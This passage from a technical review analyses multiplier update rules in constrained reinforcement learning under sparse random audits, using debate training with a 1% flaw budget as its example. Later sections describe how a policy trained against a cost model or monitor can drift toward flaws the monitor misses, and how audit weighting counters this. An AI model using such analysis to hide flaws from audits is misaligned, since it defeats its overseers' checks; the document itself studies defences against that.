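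A step size ten times larger met the limit but earned 25% less reward. A fixed weight of 1, which gives cost and reward equal influence on the policy, met the limit in all six runs and earned about the same reward as the slow multiplier. The limit was therefore achievable, and the slow multiplier had not risen far enough. With about 1,000 episodes in a run, an average excess of 13 would have raised the multiplier by only about 0.5.

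The comparison only approximates rare audits. The full cost of every 1,000-step episode was recorded, which gives much more information per episode than a verdict of flawed or not flawed.

A third example has the same 1% budget as the debates. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to keep simulated systems balanced while adjusting them as rarely as possible. Their own method overrides an action if it predicts that the system will tilt too far. They also trained a Lagrangian version that penalised such actions instead of overriding them, with a multiplier step size of 0.01 and a cap. The table gives the share of time steps in which the system actually tilted beyond the threshold, averaged over three runs.

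| System | Best checkpoint | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.0% | 43.5% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 35.4% | 59.4% |

The final pendulum policies differed between runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. The final episodes for the pole on a cart often ended early because the system failed, even though it looks safe by this measure.

The trainer could check every step, so rare audits did not cause these failures. Haroon and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The multiplier may have grown too slowly, since an excess of 35 percentage points raises λ by only 0.0035 per update, while the reward for infrequent adjustments could reach 16 per step on the quadrotor. The learning algorithm may also be responsible, because a Lagrangian method with a different algorithm had no violations on a more complex, three-dimensional quadrotor.

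None of these studies varies the audit fraction while using an adaptive multiplier. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* did vary it, but with fixed fines. The formulas for swings and lag are therefore predictions from a simple model. A researcher could test them in an existing benchmark by updating the multiplier from only a random share of the episode costs and using the rest to measure the true violation rate.

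## Update rules that damp the multiplier

The basic rule lets λ swing because it responds only to the accumulated gap between the measured rate and the budget. Newer rules also respond to the current gap, to its latest change or to a forecast of disturbances. These rules were tested on tasks that record every cost, so their behavior with 20 audits per update can only be inferred. The debate figures below are predictions from the two-equation model, with a policy that closes 5% of its gap per update, and have not been tested experimentally.

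### Proportional control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the basic rule with a PID controller, the standard tool of control engineering, which adds up a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

I ← max(0, I + measured rate − d)

λ = max(0, K_P(measured rate − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, rise in measured rate))

The gain K_I corresponds to the step size η, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the basic rule. The integral term is needed because the proportional and derivative terms are both zero when the violation rate stays at the budget, where λ should be 50.

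The proportional term adds friction. In the two-equation model, λ′ becomes ηx + K_P x′, and the spring equation becomes

x″ + (a + bK_P)x′ + ηbx = 0

With a = 0.05, b = 0.00002 and η = 500, the friction must reach 0.2 to stop the oscillation, which requires a K_P of 7,500. If costs are exact and λ* suddenly rises by 10, violations then peak 0.07 percentage points above the budget instead of 0.14, and return to it without oscillating.

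The robot experiments show the same effect. For the four-legged robot pressing buttons, a K_P of 1 removed the oscillation at all four cost limits while the robot still earned high reward. On each of the four tasks in the wider test, proportional control reduced the total cost above the limit over training for every K_I below 0.1. At higher values, the fast integral term dominated. λ also stayed fairly steady.

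Later evidence on PID control is less favourable. In the benchmark of *CSPO*, the PID method did well on some running tasks but earned very little reward on navigation. On a task where a point-like robot moves to goals, the method scored 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. *LOCU* (2026) tried similar gains on a task with several constraints and found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of gains, for example at K_I = 0.001. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* remarks that PID control often fails to beat the basic rule in practice, which fits the mixed results of Spoor and colleagues.

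With 20 audits, a clean update contributes 7,500 × (0 − 0.01) = −75 to λ, and an update with one caught flaw contributes 7,500 × (0.05 − 0.01) = +300. If the integral term is 50, λ is 0 after a clean update and 350 after an update with one caught flaw.

These jumps do not cancel out when the trainer penalises only the flaws that audits catch. A low λ has no effect in an update without a catch, because there is no penalty to multiply. λ is always high when an audit catches a flawed debate, so every caught flaw gets a multiplier of at least 300, and the integral term cannot go below zero to compensate. On the square-root reward curve, the violation rate would fall to about 0.03%, far below the budget.

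K_P has to stay below about 1,000 to leave the integral term room to correct this. A gain of 1,000 raises the step size at which oscillation begins only from 31 to about 61. Most of the damping information is also lost, because one catch gives a measured rate of 5% whether the true rate is 1% or 2%. The penalty differs between those two true rates only through the few updates with two or more catches.

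The trainer could instead compute λ from earlier batches only, so that a catch would not affect the λ that penalises it. But with a K_P of 7,500, λ would still be zero after most updates and in the hundreds after the rest. Because λ cannot go below zero, its average would stay above 60 at a violation rate of 1%, and the policy would again end up violating less often than its budget allows.

Stooke and colleagues also propose a way to avoid retuning the gains for every task. They multiply the cost gradient by the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient, so that the two have equal influence when λ = 1. Training hardly changed when they scaled the rewards by 0.1 and by 10. With audit verdicts alone, however, the cost gradient is zero in four out of five updates, which makes the ratio infinite.

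### Derivative control

The derivative term raises λ when the measured cost is climbing, before the cost passes the limit. It does not respond to falling costs, so it never loosens the penalty early. In the button task with the four-legged robot, it removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral control. It also slowed the cost's climb to the new limit when Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 in one task and from 50 to 100 in another.

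In the debate example, the measured rate moves between 0%, 5% and occasionally 10%. When the true rate is constant at 1%, the measured rate rises from one update to the next about 15% of the time, and the positive part of the change averages 0.83 percentage points. A real increase from 1% to 2% over 50 updates adds only 0.02 points per update, about a fortieth as much, so the derivative term would respond almost entirely to noise. It would also add another penalty for caught flaws, since a rise nearly always means that an audit has just caught one.

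Stooke and colleagues expected noisy costs, so they smoothed both the proportional and derivative terms with exponential moving averages. Each new measurement had a weight of 5% in the proportional average and 10% in the derivative average, and they calculated the derivative term by comparing averages 15 updates apart. With those settings, the noise in the debate trainer's derivative would have a standard deviation of about 0.64 points, while the real increase over 15 updates would be 0.3 points.

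Smoothing the proportional term makes the jumps in λ manageable. With a K_P of 7,500, one catch would raise λ by about 19 through this term instead of 375. But the smoothed term reflects the violation rate of roughly 20 updates ago, which is a long delay when violations swing in a 65-update cycle, as they do at η = 500. In the model, smoothing brings the oscillation back, with a cycle of about 49 updates. Each cycle shrinks the swings to 17% of their former size, hardly better than the 20% with no proportional term.

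### Smoothing, momentum and resets

νPI, the controller of Sohrabi and colleagues, makes this smoothing an explicit setting. With e for the current gap between measurement and budget, it computes

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)e

λ = λ₀ + κ_p ξ + κ_i × (sum of all gaps so far)

and then applies the floor at zero. If ν = 0, this is ordinary proportional-integral control. When violations are above the budget but lower than before, νPI raises λ more slowly than the basic rule, and may lower it already if the improvement is large.

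The formula also explains why momentum makes oscillation worse. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next and often speeds up the training of networks. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the common Polyak version, with momentum β and step size α, is νPI with

ν = β, κ_i = α/(1 − β), κ_p = −αβ/(1 − β)²

The proportional gain κ_p is negative whenever the momentum β is positive, so momentum reduces damping. It makes λ rise faster when violations are falling and more slowly when they are getting worse. In the debate example, β = 0.9 and α = 50 give κ_i = 500 and κ_p = −4,500. Swings that shrank under the basic rule would then no longer die out, even if costs were measured exactly.

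Sohrabi and colleagues first compared the rules on a small classification problem with known optimal multipliers. Only νPI reached them, although every method that did not diverge classified all the training data correctly. They then trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of its parameters active in each layer:

| Rule for λ | Test accuracy | Density relative to the target, across layers |
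|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 84.1% | 5 to 28 points below |
| Basic rule with resets | 85.3% | 0 to 1.2 points above |
| νPI | 86.2% | 1.7 points below to 0.1 above |

The basic rule removed far more of the network than the constraint required, which reduced accuracy somewhat. When κ_p was too large, the density stayed above the target.

Resets, also called dual restarts, set λ to zero as soon as a constraint is strictly satisfied. They work here because the trainer can calculate the density exactly. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that a noisy estimate can make a constraint look satisfied when it is still binding. This would happen constantly in the debate example, because every clean update gives a measured violation rate of 0% and triggers a reset. With η = 40, λ could reach a useful level only if flaws were common enough to make clean updates rare. In the model, the violation rate would settle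 at around 8%, eight times the budget.

Another νPI experiment, this one with noise, trained a classifier on census data to give ten demographic groups the same chance of a positive prediction. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified fluctuations in the constraints and made training unstable. With ν = 0.99, νPI reduced the largest violation faster than the basic rule did and reached a higher training accuracy (92.4% versus 89%). All methods ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%.

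The experiment is less like rare audits than it appears, because the trainer measured the constraints over the whole training set once per pass. The fluctuations therefore came from changes in the model rather than from a small sample. Under audits, a ν of 0.99 would average over about 100 updates, so with η = 500 and κ_p = 7,500, the proportional term would respond too slowly to noticeably affect a 65-update swing.

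### A quadratic penalty in the policy's objective

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds damping to the policy's objective rather than to the multiplier. In place of J(π) − λ(p − d), the policy maximises

J(π) − [max(0, λ + c(p − d))² − λ²] / (2c)

where c is a positive constant. The slope of the penalty with respect to p is max(0, λ + c(p − d)), so each additional flaw costs more as the violation rate rises. This helps most where a plain multiplier is weakest. If every flaw earns exactly 5 points, the best policy under a plain multiplier of 4.5 puts a flaw in every debate. With c = 100, the best policy has a violation rate of 1.5%, and at λ = 5 it meets the 1% budget exactly.

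Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, showed that the augmented Lagrangian method is closely related to proportional control. Its policy gradient step weights the constraint by λ + c(p − d), the same weight that a proportional term with K_P = c would give. For equality constraints, the two methods update the policy identically. For inequality constraints such as the violation budget, they converge to the same set of solutions. The equivalence requires a single ordinary gradient step between multiplier updates. PPO trains on each batch several times, and in such cases Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit quadratic penalty. They also prove that a larger gain reduces oscillation but can make the policy's problem ill-conditioned, meaning that no single step size suits all directions.

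The same equivalence applies to a term in *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which combines a quadratic penalty with PPO for robot control. Each update adds k_d times the latest change in cost to λ. Ding, Gao and colleagues call this momentum, but the changes add up to the current cost minus the starting cost, so it is a proportional term, apart from the floor at zero. They report less oscillation in simulated balancing, reaching and walking, and better results when a real robot assembled gears.

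Ding and colleagues prove convergence for unbiased gradient estimates with bounded noise and shrinking step sizes. Random audits give an unbiased estimate of the violation rate, but the quadratic penalty introduces bias because it applies only above the budget. When the true rate equals the 1% budget, the positive part of the measured excess still averages 0.82 percentage points. A trainer who put measured rates straight into the formula would therefore penalise a policy for an excess it does not have.

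Using one parameter to set both the quadratic penalty and the multiplier's step size can cause another problem. The classical method does this, but it optimises the policy, at least approximately, before each change in λ. If the policy takes small steps instead, there is too little friction for the stiffness. In the debate example, a shared value of 500 raises the friction from 0.05 to only 0.06, but 0.2 is needed. A shared value of 7,500 raises the friction to 0.2 but also increases the stiffness, so the loop oscillates with a period of about 17 updates.

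The network method for state-wise safety also shares the parameter, though it updates the multiplier less often than the policy. It multiplies the parameter by a constant, up to a cap, whenever a measure of violation exceeds the parameter's reciprocal. If a debate trainer applied this rule to the measured rate, a single catch would trigger an increase whenever the parameter was above 25. Above 100, even an update with no catches would trigger one, because its measured rate differs from the budget by one percentage point. Noise alone would therefore drive the parameter to its cap.

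CSPO keeps the two separate and divides its quadratic correction by the squared size of the cost gradient. The correction is then meant to be the smallest change in the parameters that would remove part of the excess, so it is weaker where small changes in the policy affect cost more. In the benchmark mentioned above, CSPO kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks and had the highest return among compliant methods on all four navigation tasks.

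*CSPO* lists noisy gradients from sparse costs among the method's limitations and leaves delayed or noisy cost signals to future work. With 20 audits, the cost gradient usually comes from one flawed transcript. Like CPO, the correction would then make that transcript less likely without much effect on other flaws. CSPO's optional schedule for the strength of the correction would also have only two settings, zero after an update in which the audits catch nothing and the maximum after any catch.

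### Moving targets and disturbance estimates

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance to be cancelled. The paper's update rule changes PID control in two ways.

It replaces the fixed budget with a moving target r(t) that starts from the current cost and its current trend and approaches the budget smoothly. Early in training, when the cost is far too high, the gap between cost and target stays small and λ does not shoot up. An observer then estimates the disturbance from the cost and its rate of change. With x for the measured cost, the complete rule is

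λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(x − r) + (k₂ + ω)(x′ − r′) + ωk₁∫(x − r) − r″

where k₁ and k₂ are gains and ω sets the speed of the observer. If the target stands still at the budget, this is PID control with linked gains. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a large enough ω, the disturbance estimate has a smaller error and less delay than that of pure integral control.

Each part of the method was tested with a simulated racing car that had to reach goals safely. The table gives the share of training during which the cost exceeded its limit.

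| Rule for λ | Time above the limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 84.4% | 53.4 |
| PID | 79.3% | 46.4 |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65.4% | 36.4 |
| ADRC without the adaptive observer speed | 54.1% | 34.7 |
| Full ADRC | 33.1% | 21.2 |

In the paper's main comparison on this task, ADRC with PPO spent 47.1% of training above the limit, with a standard deviation of 22 points, against 72.3% for PID. With another learning algorithm, DDPG, the figures were closer, at 68.4% for ADRC and 72.1% for PID. Raising ADRC's k₁ setting from 0.01 to 1 increased the time above the limit from 20% to 70%, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as robust to its settings.

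The moving target could help a debate trainer at the start of training if it began from a reliable estimate. A single batch of audits is too small to provide one, since it would start the target at 0% or 5%. The observer is less promising because it depends on the rate of change, which is mostly noise. The method also chooses ω from ratios of successive changes in the measured cost. At a true violation rate of 1%, two successive readings are identical about 70% of the time, so the formula would divide by zero soon after a catch.

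### A multiplier without memory

All the rules so far keep a running sum of past gaps. Structural Dual Adaptation, the method of Yu and colleagues, calculates λ afresh from each batch. It chooses the value between zero and a cap that minimises

τ log(average of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

where R and C are the reward and cost of an episode, c is the batch's average cost, and τ and β are constants. The squared term replaces the plain Lagrangian's jump between zero and the cap with a gradual response. Between the two extremes, the solution satisfies

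λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

where m(λ) is another average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised reward. Because the formula adds two averages of the cost, λ can rise above zero while the policy is still within its budget.

Convergence depends on how far the best policy moves when λ changes, multiplied by how far λ moves when the policy changes. If this product is below 1, each round of adjustment is smaller than the last, and the policy and λ converge. The proof covers policies stored as tables, with a bonus for randomness. It shows convergence to an equilibrium, which is the true optimum only if β equals λ*/m(λ*), so choosing β exactly requires knowing λ*. In the debate example with exact costs and m close to c, that choice is β = 5,000, which makes the product about 4, so the guarantee does not apply.

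The benchmark results are nevertheless strong. On the two running tasks where PPO-Lagrangian's cost exceeded the limit in about 40% of updates, the share fell to 6.7% for the four-legged robot, with almost the same reward, and to 13.0% for the two-legged one. λ moved about ten times as much per update as under PPO-Lagrangian, so large changes in the multiplier are not harmful if they follow real changes in cost.

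Part of the improvement comes from acting early. A variant that started penalising at a fixed half of the budget brought the four-legged robot's figure down to 24.8%. In HASARD, a set of video-game-like tasks that agents play from images, Structural Dual Adaptation was the only method to keep its average cost within budget in all 18 settings, and in each it had the highest reward among the compliant methods. The baseline figures came from archived runs. In one setting, Structural Dual Adaptation used only 12.8 of a permitted cost of 50.

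With rare audits, the method's lack of memory becomes a serious weakness. A clean batch has c = 0 and m = 0, so λ is zero. A batch with one catch gives a λ between 0.04β and 0.09β, depending on how strongly the weighting discounts the flawed debate. Since λ matters only when there is a catch to penalise, the method would act much like a fixed penalty, and the trainer would have to guess β instead of F. The budget would hardly matter either, since tightening it from 1% to 0.1% would only raise the lower figure from 0.04β to 0.049β.

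### Damping compared with more audits

The model also shows how much a proportional term could reduce the random swings that audit noise causes. Suppose a cost model lets λ act on every debate, and ignore the floor at zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the measured rate and u = bK_P, the standard deviation of the true rate is

σ√((u² + bη) / (2(a + u)))

The u in the denominator is the added damping, which reduces the swings. The u² in the numerator is the noise that the proportional term passes directly to λ. The table uses the smallest K_P that stops the loop from oscillating.

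| Step size η | K_P | Jump in λ from one catch | Swings in the true rate without K_P | Swings with K_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 330 | 16 | 0.20 points | 0.19 points |
| 125 | 2,500 | 125 | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |
| 500 | 7,500 | 375 | 0.70 points | 0.63 points |

Auditing 80 debates per update instead of 20 would halve every figure in the last two columns.

Proportional control, νPI, the augmented Lagrangian, ADRC and Structural Dual Adaptation therefore damp oscillation caused by the feedback loop. None of them adds the missing information about the violation rate. Smoothing comes closest because it pools audits from several updates, but the integral term already does that.

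The two problems also need different step sizes. Damping is most valuable when η is large, but a trainer with 20 audits has to keep η small because of noise. At η = 40, the loop barely oscillates, so a K_P of 330 would make little difference. A trainer who audits hundreds of debates per update could use a larger η, which would make damping worthwhile.

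## Getting more information from each audit

Auditing 80 debates per update instead of 20 would halve the random swings in the estimated violation rate, but it would quadruple the auditing work. If that is too much, the trainer can still get more from each audit. A cost model trained on past verdicts can score the debates that nobody audits, and a lightweight monitor can direct audits to the debates most likely to contain flaws. The trainer can also allow for uncertainty by using an upper bound on the violation rate instead of the estimate. However, if the trainer relies on a cost model or a monitor, training can teach the policy to produce flaws that the model or monitor misses.

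### Learning a cost from past verdicts

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, trained a cost model while the policy was still learning. Their method, RLSF, repeats these steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of episodes.
2. The trainer picks out the novel episodes, which contain at least a set number of states unlike any labelled before, and cuts each one into segments. An evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
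3. A classifier learns to predict the labels. Every state takes the label of its whole segment.
4. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier, using the classifier's costs for all the episodes.

RLSF assigns a cost to a state if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. It can therefore also assign a cost to a harmless state that often occurs near a dangerous one. With correct labels and enough data, it always assigns a cost to an unsafe state, because such a state never appears in a safe segment. As a result, RLSF tends to overestimate costs, which makes the policy safer but can reduce its reward.

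RLSF used between about 650 and 7,900 labelled episodes per task, with labels supplied by the simulator's true cost function. On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, its average return was about 80% or more of that of the best PPO-Lagrangian run with known costs. In the task where a point-like robot moves to goals, RLSF's return was 24.7 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 26.2, and both methods met the cost limit. But the robot touches obstacles so briefly that this task needed a label for every step, which came to nearly eight million labels over 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps.

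*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses labels that record only whether an episode has stayed acceptable up to a given point. A recurrent network processes the episode and assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of these factors is the estimated probability that no violation has occurred so far, and training fits this product to the labels. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so a step that sharply lowers the probability has a high cost. To make at least 90% of episodes acceptable, PPO-Lagrangian limits the average cost of an episode to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

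Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF and with PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true costs. RLSF had access to the true cost limit of 25, but TraCeS did not. The table gives reward and then true cost for four of the tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, true costs | RLSF | TraCeS | TraCeS, 1,000 labelled episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 2,522 / 16.3 |
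| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 2,086 / 21.3 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 1,657 / 22.6 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 15.8 / 13.3 |

TraCeS met the limit on all 12 tasks, even with labels capped at 1,000 episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, exceeded it on five. TraCeS earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 11 of the 12. Without a cap, it used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled episodes per task. These counts exclude an existing set of labelled episodes that the network trained on first.

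A debate trainer with 20 audits per update would collect 6,000 verdicts in 300 updates, which may be too few, and those verdicts would include only about 60 flaws. The robot episodes had a label every five or 20 steps, so 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps could supply 50,000 labels. When Low and colleagues gave TraCeS only one label at the end of each episode, it exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, even with 5,000 episodes.

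An audit of a debate can give more information than a single label, because an auditor who finds a flaw usually knows where it is. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that mark the first unsafe step. A recurrent network learns to predict from the steps so far whether an episode will contain a violation, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. The last step's cost also includes the true label minus the final prediction. If the predictions after each of four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 and the episode does contain a violation, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 1.

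The costs assigned to an episode's steps always add up to the episode's label, even when the predictions are poor. An error can assign cost to the wrong step, but it cannot change the average cost used to update the multiplier. Gelo and colleagues tested the method on highway driving and a robot arm, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. They report roughly five times fewer violations, with no statistically significant loss of reward. They did not compare it with training on full step-by-step costs, so the results don't show how much performance is lost by using sparse labels. The method also needs a label on every episode, and rare audits don't provide that.

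### How errors in the cost model reach the multiplier

RLSF and TraCeS update λ from the learned costs, so an error in the average cost pushes λ in the wrong direction. For a 1% budget, TraCeS would limit the average cost to −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If the network estimated a 2% chance of a flaw in every sound debate, the average cost would be at least 0.02, and λ would keep rising even with a policy that produced no flaws.

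Confident detection causes a different error. TraCeS caps the cost of a single step at 7. If every flawed debate had a cost of 7 and every sound one a cost of 0, the policy would meet the limit only if its violation rate were 0.14% or lower. But a flawed debate that the network gave a 99.9% probability of being sound would add only 0.001 to the cost, so λ would barely change.

RLSF tends to overestimate costs only if its classifier can tell unsafe states from safe ones, and a subtle flaw may look just like a sound step. If 1% of transcripts are flawed and each transcript has a single label, RLSF assigns a cost to such a step only if the step appears in flawed transcripts at more than 99 times the rate it appears in sound ones.

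Errors in the cost model do harm even when they average out to zero, because a policy that minimises its estimated cost favours actions whose cost the model happens to underestimate (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose a debater can argue in ten styles, all with a true violation rate of 1%, and the model's estimates have random errors of about half a percentage point. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.23% on average. If the debater switches to that style, λ falls even though the true violation rate is still 1%. Wu and colleagues saw severe underestimation and many violations when they trained simulated robots this way on data from earlier policies.

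Cost models trained on comparisons, as Safe RLHF's partly is, can also underestimate the cost of rare disasters. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that such models learn which of two episodes is worse but not by how much. Suppose 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 200. The true average is about 1, which exceeds a budget of zero. A model that scored the worst response at 5 would still rank every response correctly, but its average would be −0.94, which is within the budget. They add a margin to the training loss to push the scores of unsafe episodes further above zero. A cap on the violation rate avoids this problem because every violation counts as 1.

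A debate trainer could update λ from audits alone and use the cost model only to decide which debates to penalise. But if the model missed one kind of flaw, λ would keep rising without ever discouraging it. Extending the correction used by Gelo and colleagues to random audits solves this. Let m be the cost model's estimate that a debate is flawed, and let y be the audit's verdict, 1 for a flaw and 0 otherwise. An unaudited debate loses λm. An audited one loses

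λ[m + (y − m)/q]

With λ = 50 and q = 2%, the penalties are:

| Debate | Estimate m | Penalty if not audited | Penalty if audited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw the model recognises | 0.9 | 45 | 295 | 50 |
| Flaw the model misses | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Sound debate the model suspects | 0.5 | 25 | −1,225 | 0 |

The average penalty is correct even when the cost model is wrong, so the policy gains nothing on average by switching to flaws that the model misses. A good model also makes the penalties for most flaws small and frequent. However, a missed flaw still incurs only a rare penalty of 2,500, and PPO's clipping weakens the effect of such large penalties, so in practice the policy could still drift towards these flaws.

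### Choosing which episodes to label

RLSF and TraCeS both got better results by choosing which episodes to label. RLSF chooses novel episodes, which worked better than choosing at random when about 2,000 episodes were labelled. TraCeS chooses the episodes whose estimated cost is most uncertain. With 1,000 labelled episodes chosen at random, it exceeded the cost limit on two of 12 tasks where it otherwise stayed within the limit.

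These rules can miss well-hidden flaws. A flawed debate that resembles many sound ones is not novel, and one that the network is confidently wrong about is not uncertain, so neither would get a label. Chirra and colleagues suggest that underestimated costs correct themselves because the policy visits those states and receives feedback, whereas it avoids states with overestimated costs. That correction may not happen here, because a state that looks familiar may never get a second label. Labels chosen by a fixed rule also can't give an unbiased violation rate, because some debates have no chance of an audit.

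The trainer can avoid that bias by giving every debate some chance of an audit and weighting each flaw it catches by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a lightweight monitor flags 5% of debates, and these contain 80% of the flaws. At a violation rate of 1%, a batch of 1,000 debates has 8 flaws among the 50 flagged debates and 2 among the other 950. If the trainer audits 6 flagged debates and 14 others, each flagged debate has a 12% chance of an audit. A flaw caught in a flagged debate therefore counts as 50/6, or about 8.3 flaws, and a flaw caught in one of the others counts as 950/14, or about 68.

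The table compares ways to divide the same 20 audits.

| Flagged debates audited | Others audited | Measured rate after one catch among flagged debates | Measured rate after one catch among the others | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Chosen at random | 5% | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 6 | 14 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.5 points |
| 15 | 5 | 0.3% | 19% | 2.0 points |
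| 18 | 2 | 0.3% | 47.5% | 3.1 points |

The best split is close to 6 audits of flagged debates and 14 of unflagged ones, which gives the precision of about 52 random audits. Using nearly all the audits on flagged debates is worse than auditing at random. With 18 and 2, the trainer would find a flaw in an unflagged debate only about once in 240 updates. Until then, the measured rate would average 0.8% and λ would drift down. With η = 40, finding that one flaw would raise λ by about 19.

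Uneven audits also help to train the policy, because they find more flaws. With the split of 6 and 14, audits catch at least one flaw in about 66% of updates, compared with 18% for random audits. To keep the average penalty per flaw at λ, the trainer must weight the penalties for caught flaws in the same way. At λ = 50, the penalty is about 420 for a flaw caught in a flagged debate and about 3,400 for one caught elsewhere.

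A flaw in a flagged debate is about eight times as likely to be caught as one in an unflagged debate, so a trainer who applied the same penalty to every caught flaw would reward evading the monitor. If both kinds of flaw followed the same square-root reward curve, flaws that escaped the monitor would become about 66 times as common as those it flagged.

Weighted fines remove this incentive on average, but the monitor can still become less useful. Suppose the violation rate stays at 1% while the share of flaws that the monitor flags falls from 80% to 20%. The estimate remains unbiased, but with 6 audits of flagged cases and 14 of unflagged ones, its standard error rises to about 2.4 percentage points, slightly worse than random auditing. With 18 flagged and 2 unflagged, it rises to 6.1 points.

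*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must either answer with a set of possible labels or ask for the true one, for example when a safety monitor can pass a case to a human. Asking at random and weighting each label received by the inverse of the probability of asking gives unbiased estimates. The paper proves that varying this probability to favour some cases can't improve on a fixed rate in the worst case, though it may help when the inputs follow a pattern. A monitor provides such a pattern only while the policy keeps producing flaws that the monitor recognises.

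### Correcting the monitor's average

The trainer can also use the monitor's flags on all 1,000 debates and correct them with random audits:

corrected rate = share flagged + average over audits of (verdict − flag)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the example, the monitor flags 5% of all debates. In the audited debates, the violation rate is 4 percentage points lower than the flag rate, so the corrected rate is 1%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require the monitor's error rates to stay constant, because the latest audits measure its current errors.

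With 20 audits, however, the corrected rate has a standard error of 4.6 points, about twice what it would be without the monitor. The batch contains 42 false alarms and only 10 flaws, and auditing a false alarm changes the estimate as much as finding a missed flaw. The correction helps only if the monitor disagrees with the auditor on fewer debates than contain flaws. A monitor that flagged only 1% of debates and caught 80% of flaws would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

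The original monitor does slightly better if each flag counts as 0.16 of a flaw, because 16% of flagged debates contain a flaw. The standard error is then 2.1 points, compared with 2.2 without the monitor. This monitor is therefore much more useful for choosing audits than for correcting an average.

Averaging the correction over many updates would make it more precise, but old corrections describe how the monitor performed on earlier policies. Suppose the trainer keeps subtracting 4 points from the monitor's flag rate after the share of flaws that the monitor flags has fallen from 80% to 20%. If false alarms stay at 4.2% of debates, the corrected rate would be 0.4% when the true rate is 1%. The multiplier would then fall until the corrected rate reached 1%, when the true rate would be 4%.

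### Using an upper bound in place of the estimate

Wu and colleagues dealt with underestimated costs by making the estimates deliberately cautious. They trained several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, then replaced the single estimate with

average of the critics + k × their standard deviation

An action then gets a higher estimated cost if the critics disagree about it. The method also adds a quadratic penalty to steady the policy, which gives the critics more data near the budget and reduces their disagreement. In tests with simulated robots, a larger k generally lowered costs, but too large a value limited reward. With k = 0, training produced significantly more violations and never reached a compliant policy on two of the tasks.

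Wu and colleagues also tested the method on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, its bids missed advertisers' targets for return on investment 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice as much payment as any of them.

Disagreement between critics is a poor way to detect a flaw that no audit has found. Critics trained on the same 60 known flaws may all score a new kind of flaw as harmless, in which case the bound adds nothing. In one robot task with sparse costs, Wu and colleagues found that the bound failed to overestimate the true cost early in training because the critics had too little to learn from.

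Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, bring a statistical test into Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside for a final test. During training, the multiplier enforces

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ threshold

where K depends on the batch size, the size of the final test and the required confidence. With 90% confidence, a batch of 32 responses and 4,000 test responses, K would be about 0.97. The average cost would have to stay almost one standard deviation below the threshold. After training, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost of responses to the reserved prompts. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no chatbot at all.

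In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a chatbot whose average cost was above the threshold. By the rule of three, this is just enough to support its guarantee of a failure rate of at most 10%. With a larger model, tested once at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. HC-RLHF's caution did not make its chatbot less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30. It rated HC-RLHF's more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

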